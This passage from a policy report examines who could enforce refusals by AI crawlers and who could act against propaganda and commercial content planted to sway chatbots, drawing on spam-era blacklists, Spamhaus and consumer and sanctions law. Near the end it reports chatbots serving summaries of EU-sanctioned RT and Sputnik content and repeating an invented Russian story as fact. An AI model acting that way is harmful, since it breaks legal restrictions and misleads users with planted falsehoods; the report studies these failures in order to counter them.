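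The threat may still have had some effect. Within eleven weeks Cloudflare had an arrangement with the three companies, and Microsoft had promised to read a refusal that it did not yet support. But the CMA had ordered Google to change its controls in June, and the companies were already discussing preferences at the IETF, so it is unclear how much Cloudflare contributed.

### What "Accountable" means

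Cloudflare applies the label "Accountable" to the mixed-use crawlers it lets through. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the label as part of a "shared model" with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Cloudflare can verify some of what crawler operators do. It can confirm that a request really comes from Googlebot, see which pages the crawler fetches, and publish the results on Radar, its public statistics site. It can also block a crawler that enters a forbidden part of a site. But it cannot see what Google does with a page after Googlebot has fetched it for search, so only Google knows whether the same copy later goes into a training dataset.

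The label therefore rests partly on trust. In September Cloudflare called Bingbot Accountable although Microsoft was not due to start reading the new refusal until early 2027. So a crawler can get the label before its operator honours refusals, and Bingbot, at least, got it on the basis of a promise.

There is some reason for this trust. A company that publicly promised to leave pages out of training and then used them would risk lawsuits, embarrassment and the loss of the label. Google also has a lot to lose if Cloudflare's customers decide it has lied to them. But these incentives work only if somebody finds out, for example because an employee exposes the company.

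### One company at the gate

Of the candidates, Cloudflare has the quickest and most effective penalty. It also defines the crawler categories, classifies the crawlers, sets the defaults and sells the product. In 2026 it announced one policy in July and a different one in September, and sites and crawler operators had to adapt both times. An AI developer that Cloudflare wrongly classified would have to persuade Cloudflare to reclassify it, much as a demoted site has to persuade Google to restore its ranking.

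The power may also favour companies that are already large. Cloudflare gave the label to three of the richest companies in the world, which send websites search visitors. A small search engine or a university project that crawls for several purposes has less to bargain with. Anthropic and OpenAI are large too, but site owners who choose Disallow AI Training block their training crawlers completely, while admitting Google's crawler on a promise not to train on the site's content. If Google breaks that promise, it will have data that its rivals couldn't get.

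Cloudflare faces some checks, since site owners choose their own settings and can move to one of several other network operators with similar tools. It can block a crawler only from sites whose owners let it do so, which makes its power depend on its customers' wishes in a way that Google's ranking power doesn't, though many owners never change a default setting. Published criteria for the label, notice before changes and an independent appeal would address most of the concern. Site owners have demanded the same safeguards from Google.

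### Collective licences

A site that refuses may be open to negotiation, since many publishers would accept AI training if somebody paid for it. The largest have signed their own deals, but the bicycle shop cannot expect OpenAI to negotiate over one guide. Songwriters have dealt with this problem for over a century by joining societies that license all their members' songs to radio stations and bars, then divide the money.

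Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025 with support from publishers including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, applies the idea to websites. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to licence terms. The terms can allow free use, require credit, or set a price for each crawl or each answer that draws on a page. A non-profit collective is meant to negotiate for its members and share out the payments.

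At the IETF group's April meeting, a participant said that the scheme's categories were designed to be compatible with the group's vocabulary. A developer could then read a refusal and an offer in similar terms. However, the scheme had no major AI developer as a customer when it launched, because a developer that crawls without a licence, unlike a bar that plays music without one, may face neither an inspector nor a lawsuit.

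The collective can withhold all its members' permission at once, which no single site could do. But it depends on a network operator to block unlicensed crawlers, or on a court to give AI companies a reason to buy permission.

### American courts

American courts have given robots.txt little legal force. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting pages anyone can open without a password probably does not violate the main federal law against hacking. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of use, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

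Terms of use are less useful against a crawler that never logs in. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, because Meta's terms did not forbid collection by someone logged out. That May another judge dismissed a similar case by X, reasoning that X could not use contract law to create a private version of copyright over posts its users had written.

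The most direct ruling on refusals came in December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI. American copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, and Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done so by ignoring robots.txt. The judge disagreed and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Ziff Davis could continue with its ordinary copyright claims.

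This reasoning gives owners an incentive to use real barriers. A login page or a network block does control access, so a crawler that disguises itself to get past one may be in more legal trouble than one that ignores a text file. Blocking could then both stop most crawlers and strengthen the shop's case against the rest.

The larger dispute is whether developers need permission at all. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without consent, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. On the day it promised to honour the shared opt-out, OpenAI published an article titled *Fair use benefits everyone*. If courts accept that fair use covers training, American developers will be respecting refusals voluntarily.

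Unlike technical methods, courts can make a developer open its records. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers used computers that OpenAI provided to search the company's training data for Times articles. A small business such as a bicycle shop can't afford a lawsuit like that.

### European law

European law is closer to the publisher's position. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

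The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, has a copyright chapter that turns this into specific commitments. Developers that sign promise to:

- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable refusals when they collect training data;
- leave paywalls and other effective barriers intact, and stay away from known piracy sites;
- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works;
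- give rights holders somewhere to complain.

The chapter also encourages search engine companies to make sure that refusing training does not harm a site's place in search. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The IETF group disagrees about what this means for its work. According to the AI-generated summary of the November 2025 meetings, one participant expected the European Commission to treat an IETF standard as binding through the code, and thought the group should be careful not to give publishers control over every use of their work. Paul Keller, who co-edits the vocabulary, denied that EU law makes any of it mandatory. Both could be right, because the code refers to widely used methods as well as formal standards. If enough owners adopt the shared opt-out, a developer that signed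 the code would struggle to justify ignoring it, whether or not the IETF approves the design.

The AI Act's fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, are large enough to matter even to Google. The Act also gives the Commission the power to demand documents, which it was due to be able to use from August 2026. Small sites still have trouble detecting violations. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the official template asks large companies to list only the top tenth of the domains they crawled, by amount of content taken. A bicycle shop's site will almost certainly not be listed, so its owner will not learn whether a refusal worked.

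### British controls on Google

The CMA's order of June 2026 is narrower than the European rules because it applies only to Google, but it is more specific about what the company must do. The CMA can fine a company that disobeys up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Google responded by adding a switch to Search Console that removes a site from its AI search features. PPC Land reports that the switch covers only whole sites for now, and that Google has until 3 March 2027 to add controls for single pages. Google is also showing site owners how often their pages appear in its AI features, which they previously could not see.

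In a statement quoted by OSnews, Google says it will not use a site's choice to opt out of its AI features as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. Sites that opt out will receive no visitors from those features. Owners can test Google's promise only roughly, by watching whether their ordinary traffic falls, and for many it has been falling anyway. The CMA's supervision is much more useful than the promise alone because the CMA can ask Google for evidence.

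Other countries have not settled on a method. The Next Web's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* reports that French media organisations want their competition authority to make Google pay for the material in its AI answers, and that a German court has found Google liable over AI Overviews. The European Commission is still deciding whether EU rules require it to intervene. Google is combining AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single feature, which leaves publishers with fewer parts of the search page that they could refuse separately.

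## Who could act against content planted for AI systems

A regulator that wants crawlers to respect refusals can start with a short list of companies, but planted content can come from anyone with a website, and no regulator, court or network company has a settled role in policing it. Under Premise C, norms against planting will be effective only if some outside body imposes consequences. Outside bodies have done this to spammers before. Card networks cut off their income, and the non-profit Spamhaus published lists of their addresses, which mail servers then refused.

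### The banks behind the spam

Around 2010, much email spam advertised online shops selling medicines, fake watches or pirated software. The spammer earned a commission on each sale, and an organisation called an affiliate programme ran the shops and took card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace.

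Researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, most of them duplicates, and traced the shops it advertised to 45 affiliate programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases, and 76 got as far as a card authorisation, which identified the seller's bank. The payments went through only 13 banks, and three of those handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

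The shops could cheaply replace almost everything except the merchant accounts they needed to accept cards. A web address cost under a dollar in bulk, and hacked computers could host the pages. A merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and saw many programmes change banks, but they found only one bank they had not seen before.

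Levchenko and colleagues proposed a "financial blacklist", under which American banks would refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could update it with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. The card networks adopted a narrower method. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began sending the networks evidence from their own test purchases. The network that received the evidence then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines.

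McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes, of which 429 succeeded, and they obtained records of about 170 complaints. A merchant account nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers also recorded what happened on their next order from a programme after one of its accounts fell out of use:

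| Next order | 185 accounts without a known complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, as did all later orders | 18% | 21% |

The complaints rarely shut a programme down, but they forced programmes to change banks, which was expensive. Banks that served risky sellers commonly held back 10% of those sellers' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A shop selling $1 million of pills a month could have $600,000 held at the bank, and might lose all of it.

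Complaints worked best against pirated software, where one large manufacturer pursued every programme and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Orders stopped for good after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. These numbers are small, but a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed, though two had survived by dropping that manufacturer's products. This worked because only a brand's owner had standing to complain about its misuse.

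The pill sellers were harder to stop. Some disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Others asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, which also kept out real customers. One spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments also constrained services that rent out attacks on websites.

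The condition p × L > G helps explain why payment firms succeeded where search engines struggled. A new counterfeit shop has no honest search visitors to lose, but its bank holds its money. Payment firms have fewer chances to act against planted content, because a supplement company that invents a reviewer usually sells a legal product through an ordinary bank, and a propaganda network like Pravda sells nothing.

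### A list that mail servers consult

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998, and its main blocklist dates from 2001. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server can check the sender's network address against the list. According to Spamhaus, the server's administrator decides whether to reject messages from listed addresses or accept them and tag them for further checks.

Mail administrators choose whether to use Spamhaus's blocklist. They use it because spam annoys their customers and looking up an address is quick and usually free, and they can drop a list that blocks too much legitimate mail. Spamhaus says it protects 4.5 billion users, so a listed sender may have its mail refused across much of the world. Microsoft told one sender to ask Spamhaus for removal, according to a rejection notice that the email consultancy Word to the Wise published in 2018. Senders can look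 up why they were listed and request removal, but Spamhaus's own researchers decide whether to grant it.

The email marketer e360 Insight, which Spamhaus had listed, sued Spamhaus in Illinois. Spamhaus withdrew its defence, so the court ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11,715,000. Leyden reports in *Court junks 11m judgment against Spamhaus* that in 2007 an appeal court threw out the award and lifted an order that had barred Spamhaus from listing the company. The trial court then awarded $27,002. In the second appeal judgment, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Hamilton (2011) cut this to three dollars because e360 had based its claim on lost revenue instead of lost profit.

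The case is a weak precedent for list-makers because no court decided whether Spamhaus was entitled to list e360. But it shows how hard it is for a listed company to prove its loss. Spamhaus published the list but didn't block any email itself, and thousands of independent administrators decided how to use the list.

Spamhaus has also listed the wrong people. In 2010 it wanted Microlines, a small Latvian internet provider, to cut off a customer Spamhaus accused of controlling hacked computers. Spamhaus got no reply, according to Help Net Security's *Spamhaus disputes with Latvia's top-level domain registry over blocked IP ranges*, so it pressured the larger company that connected Microlines to the internet. On 4 June it listed the mail servers behind that company's address for complaints. The servers belonged to an institute at the University of Latvia, which handled the complaints under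 contract and also ran email for academics, businesses and public bodies.

Spamhaus lifted the listing within hours. On 13 July it made the same mistake with a larger block of the institute's addresses and corrected it that evening. *CERT NIC.LV vs Spamhaus*, a report by the institute's computer emergency team, says that Spamhaus never apologised and that a wrongly listed network had nowhere to appeal. The team called for an independent adjudicator. Linford replied that the Latvians had negligently ignored his organisation's reports. He may have been right about the hacked computers, but the institute's users had nothing to do with them.

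Smaller blocklists can fail completely. In 2019 HetrixTools, a blocklist monitor, recorded one that listed every .com domain and another that marked every internet address as a source of spam. Errors seem uncommon on Spamhaus's lists. When one of its automated lists wrongly included the mailing list of North American network operators in August 2025, a participant in Levine (2025), in *FYI*, called the error rate "quite low" and was surprised by the mistake.

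### Candidates for planted content

| Candidate | What it can withhold | What it reaches | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blocklist | Access to the models and answers of every developer that uses it | Known networks | The list's operator |
| Dataset maintainer | A place in a widely used dataset | Content aimed at training | The maintainer, if it wishes |
| Search engine | A place in AI answers, and search visitors | Content aimed at live answers | Mostly the search engine |
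| Registrar or hosting firm | A web address or a server | Sites that break its terms or the law | The firm, then a court |
| Consumer regulator | Money, through fines | Fake reviews and hidden advertising | Courts |
| Sanctions authority | Legal permission to distribute | Named state outlets | Courts |

### A shared list for AI developers

AI developers do not appear to run a joint blocklist yet, but others have offered to supply one. In October 2026 GDI suggested a "dynamic exclusion list" to keep sites that belong to hostile states out of chatbots' answers. NewsGuard already sells a similar service called FAILSafe. Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, describes it in *AI and Data Voids* as a live feed of corrections to false claims, which can also track the sites that spread them.

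Sadeghi concedes that a list of sites has limits. The Pravda network keeps adding web addresses, and most of its articles also appear elsewhere. In NewsGuard's audit of May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. A list of false claims can be used to identify a story even when it moves to another site. But somebody has to decide which claims are false, and that is hardest in a war.

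Compiling a list of disguised sites requires only evidence of who runs them, so it fits the test of whether a page depends on concealment. The list would miss lies on openly owned sites, but readers can at least see who runs those. An AI developer could also follow the mail administrators' example and tag listed pages instead of rejecting them, so that a chatbot names the real owner when it uses one.

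A shared list would work mainly by lowering G, as a single developer's filter would. Its advantage is that one investigation could protect every chatbot, including those of small companies that can't afford investigators.

### Common Crawl

Many AI developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit publishes. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material in the archive from the Pravda network and from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of firms that run fake news sites promoting China's views. It also reported signs that AI models had learned from this material.

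Common Crawl could drop sites that plant content for AI systems from future releases, and every developer that used the new archive would benefit without doing anything. But developers have already copied the old releases, and the largest companies also run their own crawlers. AI systems that retrieve pages from the live web could also still find the planted content.

Removing the pages from Common Crawl's archive would also make propaganda harder to study, since DFRLab could audit the archive only because the pages were in it. Common Crawl could instead keep the pages and publish a separate file that identifies them, so that developers could filter them out of training data and researchers could still read them. Site owners could dispute specific entries, though Common Crawl, a small non-profit, would need someone to review the disputes.

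### Search indexes and hosting firms

Some chatbots use another company's search index, so a search engine can protect several AI products by removing one site. It can also take away the site's ordinary visitors, which gives it more leverage over an established business than anyone else in the table has. But demotion works poorly in a data void. If only one page on the web describes an invented event, that page will rank first even if the search engine halves its score. The search engine would have to notice the problem, on a subject that hardly anyone searches for, and then remove the page or withhold it from chatbots.

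At least one hosting provider has already blocked planted sites. InternetUA summarises a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency. The agency planned imitations of Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three such sites for Armenia went online before a hosting provider blocked them. A plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages, with hundreds of edits a month.

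The history of spam gives little reason to expect much from hosting and domain firms. A single Russian registrar had supplied almost 40% of the web addresses in Levchenko and colleagues' data, but a spammer could switch to another registrar. Fake encyclopedias may be somewhat harder to replace than spammers' shops, because a new address has no links or history to help it rank. But their operators can copy the text to a new site in minutes. To be collected for training, a page also needs to be online only when a crawler visits, so a takedown a month later comes too late.

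### Fake reviews and hidden advertising

Consumer law fits commercial planting better than any search engine rule does. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024. It also bars a company from presenting a website it controls as an independent source of reviews of the kind of product it sells. Each knowing violation can cost more than $50,000. In Britain, since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for fake reviews without first going to court. EU law also bans fake reviews.

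The American rule on fake reviews does not cover a bicycle shop that ranks itself first in a list on its own site, under its own name, but it forbids the shop from publishing the same list in an invented cycling magazine. The law therefore draws roughly the same line as the concealment test. The law also covers paid mentions in plain text, for which Google has no label, because advertisers generally have to disclose payment.

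It is less clear how the law would treat text that only machines read. Consumer law protects people, so a regulator would probably have to show that a chatbot had repeated the text's claims to customers. That would be hard to prove because a chatbot's answers vary. The chatbot's developer has the best evidence, including records of which pages its system retrieved, and could report the worst offenders.

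The fines are large enough to matter to a company with assets. The retailer in the earlier example stood to gain £100,000 from planted content. If the fine were £2 million, a regulator would have to catch more than one in twenty such retailers to deter them. Regulators rarely come close to that rate with ordinary fake reviews, judging by how common those reviews still are online. A seller with a throwaway website in another country is even less likely to be deterred.

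### Sanctions on state media

The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and the European Commission said the ban extended to search engines. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, tested whether six chatbots complied. *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026) reports that three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after reading that the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names the three.

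The testers asked for news from these outlets by name. Somebody who requests an RT article and gets one has not been deceived, so the test is better evidence about compliance with sanctions than about planted content. RT's material published under another name is a harder problem. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that sanctioned material remained easy to reach in the EU, partly through that network. Sanctions apply to named outlets, so republishing the material under a new name is enough to avoid them.

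Internet providers have blocked too much. NLconnect, a Dutch industry group, didn't check the 796 web addresses it sent its members to block. TorrentFreak's *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires* found that customers of one large provider could no longer open Weibo, a Chinese social network, or ShareChat, an Indian one. Providers risk breaking the law if they block too little, but blocking too much mostly inconveniences other people. AI companies under the same legal threat would have the same reason to be careless.

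The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. ChatGPT's search feature passed that number of users in 2025, by OpenAI's own count. Such a law punishes the company that repeats planted content, which gives developers more reason to filter it but adds no penalty for the propagandist who planted it.

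### Objections to a shared list

The strongest objection to a shared list is that it might exclude legitimate but unpopular sources. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) has run an exclusion list for advertisers, and in 2024 the British opinion site UnHerd said it was on that list because of articles about transgender issues. UnHerd publishes under its own name and is open about its views, so a list limited to sites that disguise their owners would not have included it. But list-makers are often tempted to add other sites they consider harmful.

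Automatic filters can exclude minorities without anyone intending it. Google made its C4 dataset from Common Crawl partly by dropping every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities. In 2021 researchers found that this filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A shared blocklist of sites would spread a mistake like that to every developer who used it, and a small publisher might never find out. It would help to notify listed sites and let them appeal to an independent body. These safeguards matter more here than in email, where a rejected message comes back to its sender.

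Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their findings to themselves. A company that works out how to detect planted pages has a better product than its rivals, and publishing the method would help the people planting them. An agreement among the largest AI companies to exclude certain publishers could draw scrutiny from competition regulators. Spamhaus avoided most of these problems because it collected the evidence itself, so Google and Microsoft could consult the same outside list without exchanging secrets.

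The bigger difference from email may be who notices the problem. People complained about spam in their inboxes, which gave mail operators a good reason to look for help. Someone who gets a planted claim from a chatbot usually doesn't know it, and as Sadeghi points out, the conversation is private, so there is no public post for anyone to flag. OpenAI told reporters it was working to detect covert influence campaigns, according to InternetUA, but users can't easily tell how well that work is going.

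States are the hardest case. The Social Design Agency kept planning sites while under American, British and EU sanctions. But it is a contractor that presumably has to show results to its client, so it might eventually lose the contract if filters made its pages useless. It could also avoid this by reporting how many pages it published instead of what effect they had.

Premise C therefore holds better for commerce than for propaganda. Companies that can lose search visitors or pay fines might follow a norm against planting content if Google and consumer regulators enforced it. None of the candidates can make a foreign government follow such a norm. Against state propaganda, developers have to rely on making the planted content ineffective, and an outside body can help by finding the sites that publish it.

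### Publishing where little exists

People can also counter planted content by publishing accurate pages, which excludes nobody. In a data void, where little reliable information exists on a topic, one good page may help more than another filter. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about the killings in Bucha, which journalists covered in many languages, only DeepSeek failed to identify them as a Russian atrocity, instead giving the Chinese government's position. The chatbots did worse with Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian media invented and reported dead in Ukraine; several repeated the story as fact.

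Small languages have the same problem as obscure subjects. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. A public broadcaster could fill many gaps by paying a few translators to put its main fact-checks into Gaelic, and this would require no appeals because nobody would lose anything.

The main weakness of this approach is that a story invented in minutes can take days to check. An organisation can't publish corrections to lies it hasn't heard. The first claim may also persist, as Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog title did. Still, a chatbot that finds both the lie and a correction can at least report that they conflict.

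Corrections also have to be published where chatbots can read them. The Danish military denied the Hansen story in an email to NewsGuard, which helps a chatbot only once somebody publishes the denial on an open page. News sites that block AI crawlers usually block them from fact-checks too, but they could exempt those pages with one extra line in robots.txt. Fact-checks rarely bring in much of a site's revenue, and readers who get the correction from a chatbot still learn that the story is false.
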